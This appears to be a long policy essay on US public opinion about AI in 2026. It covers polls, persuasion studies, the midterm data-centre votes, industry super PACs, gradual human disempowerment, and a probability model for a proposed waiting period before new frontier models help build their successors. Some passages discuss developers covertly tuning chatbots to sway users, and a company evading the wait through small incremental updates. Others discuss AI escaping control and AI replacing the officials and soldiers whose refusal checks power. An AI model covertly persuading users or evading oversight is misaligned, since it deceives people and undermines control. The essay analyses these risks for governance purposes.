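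Advocacy groups also commission polls, and their wording deserves extra attention. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), from an environmental campaign group, found that 52% would not support data centres near where people live, and that another 8% would not support one in their own community. The combined 60% falls between the Annenberg and Quinnipiac figures, so there is no sign that the sponsor inflated it. A sponsor can still influence the debate by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publish. Advocacy polls may also sample a different population. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from a group that favours AI regulation, uses an online sample of 1,007 likely voters (±4.2 points) rather than all adults.

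Many respondents know little about AI, even though 70% told Gallup they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a third of respondents were not sure whether the United States or China was ahead. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 Americans, found that people could name a wide range of risks and still be unaware of harms in how companies develop the systems they use.

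The public's broad wish for caution looks firm, since it has lasted about four years and appears however pollsters word the question. Opinions on particular policies are probably much less firm. A voter who wants AI to slow down is unlikely to have a settled view on whether a treaty should limit training to 10^24 operations or 10^27, and could be persuaded to support either.

### Everyday harms or catastrophe

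People who want stricter rules disagree about which dangers to emphasise. Critics of catastrophic warnings say talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

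The catastrophe headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was only borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

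Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. They do not show whether extinction warnings distract newspapers or legislatures, which have limited space and time. The experiments ran in the first half of 2024, so the results may not describe how people react after a year of real incidents.

Trippenbach and colleagues instead object that catastrophic warnings don't get people to act. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They therefore recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children, and use the resulting public pressure to win rules that also reduce the larger risks.

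A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025 tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The ranking is informative but relative. One of the four messages on the screen has to be the least compelling, even if all of them, or none, would move someone to write to their representative. The test also recorded what people found persuasive, not what they did afterwards. Even the winning theme calls for caution, because people in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action. Most of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, which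 gives them useful experience but also a stake in the answer.

A campaign about jobs might also lead to a law that leaves other dangers unaddressed. Voters who fear unemployment may be satisfied with retraining grants or a tax on automation, neither of which would help anyone discover whether a new model can escape its developer's control. But a campaign about extinction won't lead to any law if it persuades nobody. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that concern about one danger reduces concern about another, so campaigners may not have to choose. They could start with a harm that people recognise and ask for measures that address several dangers, such as compulsory incident reports or independent testing.

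### Chatbots that change minds

Conversational AI gives campaigners a more powerful tool than headlines. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. A conversation with a model changed opinions 41–52% more than a written message from the same model did. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

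Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying large amounts of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In the conversations that the researchers followed up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. A shift of ten points would therefore shrink to about four, which could still decide a close referendum if the conversations reached enough people shortly before the vote.

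AI models are less persuasive when people already have strong loyalties. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 US presidential election. A model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was around 10 points.

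These experiments probably overstate what a campaign could achieve, because the participants had agreed to take part and most people would not choose to spend several minutes arguing with a political chatbot. However, many people already ask chatbots for information, and opinions on AI policy are likely to be easier to change than a preference for president. Frontier developers have a direct interest in AI policy and control how these chatbots are trained and instructed. Users would find it very hard to tell whether a company had adjusted its model to argue against regulation or for rules that suited the company.

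## How public opinion affects decisions

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but an opinion has no effect until it changes what somebody with authority does. Usually, some people must first care enough to base their vote on the issue, join a group or call a legislator's office. Politicians must then notice, and they need a workable measure and enough votes to pass it. Public opinion can fail to influence decisions at any of these steps. But politicians sometimes respond before voters act. For example, a governor who expects voters to punish support for data centres may withdraw that support months before an election.

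### Whose opinions count

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Opinion seemed to affect policy more than the reverse, though they warned against concluding that American government is responsive in general. The rise in concern about AI after ChatGPT's release was large and has lasted, but it is unclear whether AI is a salient issue.

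A later study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), seemed to show that ordinary people's opinions hardly matter. Gilens and Page took 1,779 policy changes from opinion polls and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They compared the results with the views of people on middle incomes and at the 90th income percentile, and with the positions of organised interest groups.

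Middle-income opinion, affluent opinion and interest groups' positions each predicted policy when tested alone. In a statistical model that included all three, the effect of middle-income opinion almost disappeared. A proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many middle-income citizens supported it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five, and from 16% to 47% as interest groups went from strongly opposed to strongly in favour.

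Several political scientists dispute Gilens and Page's findings. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, questioned whether their method could establish causation, and Gilens and Page published a response. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win*, found that the rich and the middle class agreed more than 90% of the time, and that the rich won only 53% of their disagreements. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that policy ended up about where the middle class would want it. According to Enns's *Reconsidering the Middle*, Gilens replied that there was too little coincidental representation to satisfy middle-income people.

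The most recent criticism is of Gilens's earlier choice to study only policies on which support among rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows how this can mislead through Simpson's paradox. Suppose that more support among the poor improves a policy's chances of passing, both among policies the rich like more than the poor do and among those they like less. This relationship can still disappear when a researcher combines the two sets of policies, because those the rich like more pass more often and tend to have less support among the poor.

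Those policies may pass more often because of the rich, so the paradox does not prove that everybody has equal influence, and Enns does not claim that it does. In Enns's view, the data cannot separate the influence of different income groups, but they do show that policy reflects the preferences of the public as a whole, even after allowing for interest groups. The data are also of little use for judging the influence of billionaires, because a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers might earn together.

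Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only 43% of the time, whereas majorities who opposed a change usually got their way. This finding does not depend on the dispute above, and it matters more for AI. State governments seem more responsive than they used to be, but MIT News reports that large shifts in state policy come from small steps over many years. American institutions are therefore slow to make the kind of change that supporters of new AI rules want.

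### From concern to action

Far more people have an opinion about AI than act on it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Among those who had not read a political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Almost 43% of the full sample said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% signed when they had the chance. If all Americans behaved like the sample, the petitions would still collect 6.8 million signatures.

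*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* draws on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, some of whom first read a fictitious politician's statement about AI. A pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. Optimistic and balanced statements made people about three points less willing to sign a petition. A party that starts talking about AI may therefore change what people want without getting more of them to act, which could help explain why most parties had avoided the subject. The paper argues that whether parties take up AI will depend on who people think is gaining and losing from it.

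AI has become more salient to the public since then, though from a very low level. An undated essay, *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, cites a Gallup series in which fewer than 0.5% of Americans named computers and technology as the country's most important problem. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) reports that AI gained more salience among US voters in 2025 than any other issue.

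Policy can change suddenly even when opinion does not. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained this with the idea of a policy window, which opens when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a solution ready, and the political mood favours action. People who have promoted a proposal for years can then attach it to that problem. The window usually closes quickly, so they rarely have time to design something new.

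Disasters often create opportunities to change policy. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful, and which officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Their effect depends on who is organised to use them. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed Congress for better preparation. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, and the debate was mainly about relief.

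The Hugging Face intrusion was a fairly typical focusing event, and members of Congress responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. The Medicare breach was less typical, because OpenAI knew about it for a month before Australia did. A developer that decides when to disclose an incident has some influence over whether and when a policy window opens.

### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Voters also decided 41 local ballot contests about data centres that day. Opponents of development won 40 of them, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. According to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, voters passed 27 measures, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month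 moratoriums, and defeated 13 that favoured development. Nine of these 40 votes were advisory and have no legal force. By mid-November, opponents had won 46 of the year's 47 contests, according to McCauley (2026) in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

The places that voted are not a random sample of the country, because people are most likely to organise a petition where opposition is already strong. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures in September, 31 of them put on the ballot by citizens' petitions. Still, it can take few signatures to get a decision. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents submitted 425 signatures to force a vote on an ordinance authorising up to $50 billion in bonds for a data centre.

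AI mattered much less in the choice of candidates. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found AI was the main reason for 1% of votes, the lowest share of any option. But when Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

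These results are compatible. A ballot measure covers a single issue, so anyone who dislikes data centres can vote against them without giving up anything else, but a voter choosing a senator has to weigh AI against prices, corruption and the president. Buchanan's figure may also be too low, since someone angry that a data centre had raised their electricity bill might well have named the cost of living instead.

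Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) suggests a larger effect. The magazine had rated every member of Congress on a scale from "AI skeptic" to "AI booster", and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This count means little without the share of boosters among all Republicans in close seats, which Newsweek does not give. If the share was 80%, about 12 of any 15 losers would be boosters even if AI made no difference. If it was 50%, 13 would be very unlikely by chance. Even then, boosters might have lost for another reason, such as being closer to an unpopular president.

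Politicians' behaviour is better evidence that AI mattered. Newsweek reports that groups aligned with the Democrats spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, so campaign professionals evidently expected the subject to win votes. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, noticed that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He had not seen their private polling and was guessing at their reasons. The Texas governor still lost the election. Mansoor (2026) reports in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* that the incoming Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have all promised moratoriums on new data centres.

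### What the industry's money achieved

AI companies and investors tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but cannot give money to candidates. They spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the money came from two rival networks:

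- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a somewhat lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and so was not an obvious ally for Leading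 the Future.

After the primaries the networks became more cautious. Days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest sum was the $4.8 million that groups linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

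Super PACs can claim impressive records if they mostly support candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups imitated. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%, but by White's count its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The claimed rate matters because members of Congress who believe it may be afraid to oppose the industry.

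An industry that loses elections can still influence policy. Gilens and Page cite the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who suggested that business groups do best when few people are watching. By that reasoning, the AI industry should have much more influence over how a committee defines "frontier model" than over a televised Senate race.

The political system's resistance to change can also work against the AI industry. Stan (2026) explains in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that Leading the Future's chief aim is to block state AI rules. Overriding the rules already in force would require Congress to pass a law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill.

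### A building and a model

A town can stop a data centre because the developer needs land, power and water there, and usually a zoning decision. Local residents can see the site and will live with some of its drawbacks. Stopping the project also requires no expertise, because the alternative is to leave the land as it is.

Towns can ban data centers but have no authority over AI models, which a company can train in another state or country and offer everywhere the next day. Simply refusing a model is rarely possible, so someone has to decide which models to test, what counts as dangerous and who may order a delay. Local bans could slow AI a little by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. But a company that loses a site in Ohio can build in Texas or abroad, and the move doesn't make its models safer. If it moves to a country that refuses inspectors, verifying an international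 agreement on AI becomes harder.

Laws and bills about buildings and models have had different results so far.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law | Requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law | Imposes similar duties |
| Local ballot measures | 27 approved on 3 November | Ban, delay or restrict data centres, or express opposition to them |
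| Ratepayer Protection Act (Congress) | Failed | Would spare households and small businesses the cost of grid upgrades for data centres |
| National data centre moratorium (Congress) | Proposed | Would halt new AI data centres |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Congress) | Proposed | Would let Homeland Security shut down or throttle dangerous models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Congress) | Proposed | Would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development |

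Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the last of these in September. Their bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

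Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump can veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his signature, so the election's first practical effect on frontier developers may be that committees can demand the answers OpenAI declined to give Casar.

### Whether alarm leads to bad laws

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that AI safety advocates should be wary of public attention. Once AI becomes a leading political issue, Leicht expects people to blame it for whatever is already making them unhappy. If unemployment rises for some other reason, voters will still connect it with AI, and politicians will use AI to support causes they already believed in. On this view, the strength of the resulting laws will depend more on the economy than on how dangerous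 AI is.

Leicht accepts that public pressure is effective at preventing things. A coalition that included artists in Nashville and people who fear extinction defeated attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Its members only had to agree on what they opposed, and have found it much harder to agree on what to do instead. Leicht thinks the same politics produced a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and considers the bill an ineffective version of a bad idea.

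The worry is greatest for measures that have to be precise. Leicht expects most heavy-handed safety rules to make developers keep their best models for internal use, where democratic governments have less influence over them. In another essay, *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht predicts that the worst moment will come after human-level AI has disrupted jobs but before anyone builds superintelligence. Governments will then be open to drastic measures, some of which could be disastrous, such as hastily nationalising AI development. Leicht wants experts and companies to reach compromises beforehand, away from public attention, and to prepare sensible versions of the policies that angry voters are likely to demand.

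Leicht admits that this position is uncomfortable in a democracy, but argues that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution first and that voters can judge them on the results. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* also warns that a backlash tends to produce blunt restrictions, citing the several-year pause on new data centre connections to the electricity grid around Dublin.

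The opposing argument is that there will be no serious rules without public alarm. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* describes three ways in which hostility to AI could help. It encourages people with inside knowledge to speak out, because they can expect a sympathetic audience. It pushes companies into public promises that activists and investors can later hold them to. It also makes a careless company worry that an attorney general or state senator will build a reputation by targeting it. Like Leicht, the essay argues that public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them, but it presents this as an advantage when the aim is to slow something down.

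Quiet compromise also requires an industry that wants to compromise. Leicht concedes that when companies fight all regulation, supporters of regulation have little choice but to turn to the public. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and aimed to override state laws, which suggests that at least part of the industry preferred to fight.

Leicht's approach may also be too slow. He would like policymakers to have a calm period until at least the November 2028 presidential election, but the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, waiting for calm deliberation could use up the time when rules would matter most. Waiting would be much less risky if AGI is more likely to arrive around 2050.

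Public alarm is probably necessary to pass any measure that powerful companies oppose, but it doesn't determine the details. Kingdon's account implies that these will come from whatever proposals exist when a policy window opens. Leicht's advice to draft good policies early is therefore worth following, even for people who reject the advice to keep the subject quiet. A crude bill can also improve once it attracts attention, as may have happened with Casar's narrower ban on self-improving AI.

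### Influence where elections do not decide

Chinese citizens cannot vote out the leaders who decide national AI policy, but their opinions still have some influence. Enns notes that even authoritarian governments take account of public opinion. One reason is that they fear unrest. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent requests for help with welfare benefits to county governments across China. Officials were more likely to respond if the request mentioned possible collective action or a complaint to their superiors.

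Public pressure in China works best on visible, local grievances, such as unpaid benefits or a polluting factory. Mass unemployment caused by AI would probably alarm the Chinese leadership as much as any elected government. A secret training run would not cause protests, so Chinese leaders have much more freedom on that subject. They may pay more attention to scientists and Party officials who understand the danger.

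Public opinion can affect a frontier developer through its employees, customers and investors, although elections do not directly decide what happens inside the company. Employees have the most influence because they are hard to replace and can leave for a competitor. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board fired Sam Altman, and he was reinstated within days. Customers can switch to another model, but few will do so over a safety policy they have never read. Investors can sometimes force changes that the public cannot. In 2018, ExxonMobil published reports on its climate risks after resisting sustained shareholder pressure for years. Outside shareholders would find this harder at Meta or Alphabet, where the founders hold most of the votes.

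### Whether public leverage will last

Ordinary people had some power over their rulers long before most could vote, because rulers needed their work, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could slowly remove this dependence. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. If AI does most of the work, a government can tax a few AI companies instead of millions of employees and run its offices and police with far fewer people.

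The public could lose influence over decisions without anyone planning it, unlike in an AI-enabled coup. A company that replaces an accountant with a cheaper AI system is acting sensibly, and so is an agency that automates its decisions to clear a backlog. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying for favourable rules, while AI systems that write the news and keep people company influence what voters ask for. People might keep all their formal rights but achieve less and less by using them.

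A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians still seek their support because they vote in large numbers. However, votes depend on officials and soldiers being able to refuse to go along with those in charge, which is also what makes coups difficult. If AI systems replaced these officials and soldiers, a pensioner's vote would matter only to the extent that whoever controlled the systems was willing to respect it.

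Oil-rich countries are an imperfect guide to what might happen with AI. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and many such governments are not very accountable. Norway is an exception, and it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. That suggests strong institutions can survive citizens' loss of economic leverage if people build them first. But this is only weak reassurance about AI, because Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its schools, courts and army.

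Companies and governments still depend heavily on human labour, so the danger is not immediate. In the United States, payroll taxes alone provide about a third of federal revenue. If the argument is right, though, people can bargain more effectively now than they will be able to later over issues such as taxes on AI profits, shares in AI companies and limits on automating the police.

Data centres are already a small example of how people have less leverage over a business that needs few workers. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described them as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". A town can refuse permission before construction starts, but once the data centre is running, few local people work there, so few can strike as factory workers could at any time.

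## How the three factors combine: the case of a 90-day wait

Slowing down AI research takes technical tools, legal authority and political support at once, whereas a town can turn down a data centre without much outside help. The plan Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 30 November 2026 is a useful test because it includes a specific measure. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

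### The whole plan

The wait is one of five principles that Amodei wants Congress to write into law for companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would also publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk, but only through a defined administrative process.
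- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do.
- A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future frontier models during a waiting period. This would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
- An agency would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

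Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, though he criticizes much else in the plan.

The wait is much milder than a pause. Companies could keep training models, and under Amodei's wording they could also sell the new model during the wait.

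Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Its safety and security teams may still use the model during that time. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

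### What the wait would buy

AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though this doesn't mean they make eight times as much progress. If each new model immediately speeds up work on its successor, the successor arrives sooner and speeds up the work even more. Amodei compares the 90-day wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

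However, researchers would keep working during the wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how long such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence.

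| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

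Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had written about in September. In their results, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, but each day of a 60-day wait delays it by only about 2.1 days. At the 60-day rate, a year's delay would need a wait of roughly six months, and probably longer, because the effect per day seems to shrink as the wait gets longer. The agency's power to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more than the wait's initial length.

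The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, had compared it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, he revised that speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

### Noticing a much stronger model

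The wait applies only if somebody decides that a model is significantly more capable. A company could avoid it by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. Five updates that each make a model 4% better compound to a 22% improvement, although no single update looks significant.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a solution. Each new version would be compared with the last model that completed its wait, so small updates would eventually trigger a new one. A company that wrongly said its model was exempt would face a penalty.

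The comparison still needs a measure that people trust. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up had a wide range, so its size is open to dispute. For now, companies mostly judge themselves. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A company under more commercial pressure might have interpreted similar evidence differently.

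### Who could order the wait

Each developer can order its own staff to wait, but no US agency has clear authority to order every developer to wait. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office responsible for today's voluntary tests, is a plausible candidate for that authority. In June, OpenAI proposed making it the government's main body for evaluating frontier models and measuring self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

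OpenAI's blueprint would write several state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, also argues that a federal law must override state laws. Amodei wants nearly the opposite. Lawmakers who agree that Washington should regulate frontier AI could therefore still fail to pass a bill because they disagree about whether it should override state laws.

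President Trump could also veto the bill. His adviser David Sacks opposes the November plan. The resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had set off the new calls for reform, and Sacks suggested in September that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) describes the dispute.

Even a successful bill could come too late if AI fully automates AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects. Until a law took effect, companies would wait only if they chose to.

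### Checking that a company is waiting

Under annawang's scheme, a company sends an auditor a hash, or identifying code, of each new version, and the waiting period starts on the day it is sent. If a company files a version every week, one will soon clear the waiting period every week, and its researchers will work a fixed number of days behind the newest version.

The hash proves that a version existed on a certain date but doesn't show how staff used it. Evaluators would need records of who ran the model and for what purpose. Their job would be easier if the company kept the model on separate computers that its capability researchers could not reach. Anthropic already keeps its most sensitive models on restricted clusters, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

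The exemption for safety work would be the hardest part to enforce. A safety team might ask the new model to write software that finds errors in training data, and another team could use the same software to train a more capable model. An evaluator could see who had used the model but might have to guess why.

The scheme also has an emergency exception. If a harmful model were already causing damage, the auditor could let the company use one named version early to respond to that incident.

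### Rivals who do not wait

If Anthropic alone waited 60 to 90 days after each new model, the wait would delay full automation of its research by about two months, on Lifland's figures. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose most or all of any lead it had. A 14-day wait would delay automation by about two weeks, which may be why Anthropic chose the shorter period.

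VandeHei and Allen report that on the same day, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, to be raised only as safeguards are shown to work. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh notes that their essay doesn't specify a waiting period, a role for government or a means of enforcement. Anthropic therefore has good reason to think that OpenAI wants to slow down, but no assurance that it will wait.

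Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A two-month delay would fit within that lead. The longer delays in Lifland's estimates might exceed the lead if it is closer to the three months that public models suggest. A wait of six or nine months would be riskier still without China's agreement.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei rarely mentions international coordination in the November essay, which Lifland takes as a sign that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to be enough.

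### Support that outlasts the cost

At first the wait would have little effect on the public, because companies could still sell their new models. Investors would notice sooner. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before the announcement, and they were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading that day. The price did not immediately fall on news of a 14-day wait, though one morning's trading can't show what investors thought of the plan. A compulsory 90-day wait would test their tolerance more.

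Distrust of the people proposing the wait is a bigger problem. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI leaders were becoming a political liability in Washington. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) found that the November proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In June, Anthropic had already called for a slowdown, days after confidentially filing to go public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy.

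Polls suggest that voters would accept some delay for safety but are divided over working with other countries. Support would probably be hardest to maintain if a Chinese company released a stronger model during an American wait.

### A simple model of the odds

These requirements fit into a rough calculation. "Tools" means that somebody can recognise a much stronger model and check how a company uses it. "Authority" means that somebody can order all the American frontier developers to wait. "Support" means that enough politicians, companies and voters back the order for as long as it lasts. The wait is usable only if all three are in place, so

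P(usable) = P(tools) × P(authority given tools) × P(support given both).

This example uses invented values of 0.6 for tools, 0.4 for authority and 0.7 for support to show how the calculation works.

| Change | Tools | Authority | Support | Chance that the wait is usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.168 |
| Better tools | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.224 |
| More authority | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.252 |
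| More support | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.216 |

Each factor looks fairly high on its own, but together they give the wait only about a one-in-six chance. Adding 0.2 to authority helps most because authority is the weakest factor. The gain from adding 0.2 to any factor is 0.2 times the product of the other two, which is largest for the weakest factor. Even if authority were certain, the chance would rise only to 0.42, because the tools or the support could still fail.

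The advice to work on the weakest factor assumes that raising any factor by 0.2 takes the same effort. If the same effort instead raised any factor by a quarter of its present value, the result would be 0.21 whichever factor people chose. Getting a federal law past a hostile president may also take far more effort than designing a better test. A funder should therefore compare the gain per dollar or per year of work, and might reasonably start with the tools.

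### Where the model fails

The calculation changes one factor at a time, but in practice the factors move together. For example, a reliable test for much stronger models could make legislators more willing to create an agency to use it. If raising tools to 0.8 also raised authority from 0.4 to 0.5, the chance would be 0.28, higher than in any row of the table.

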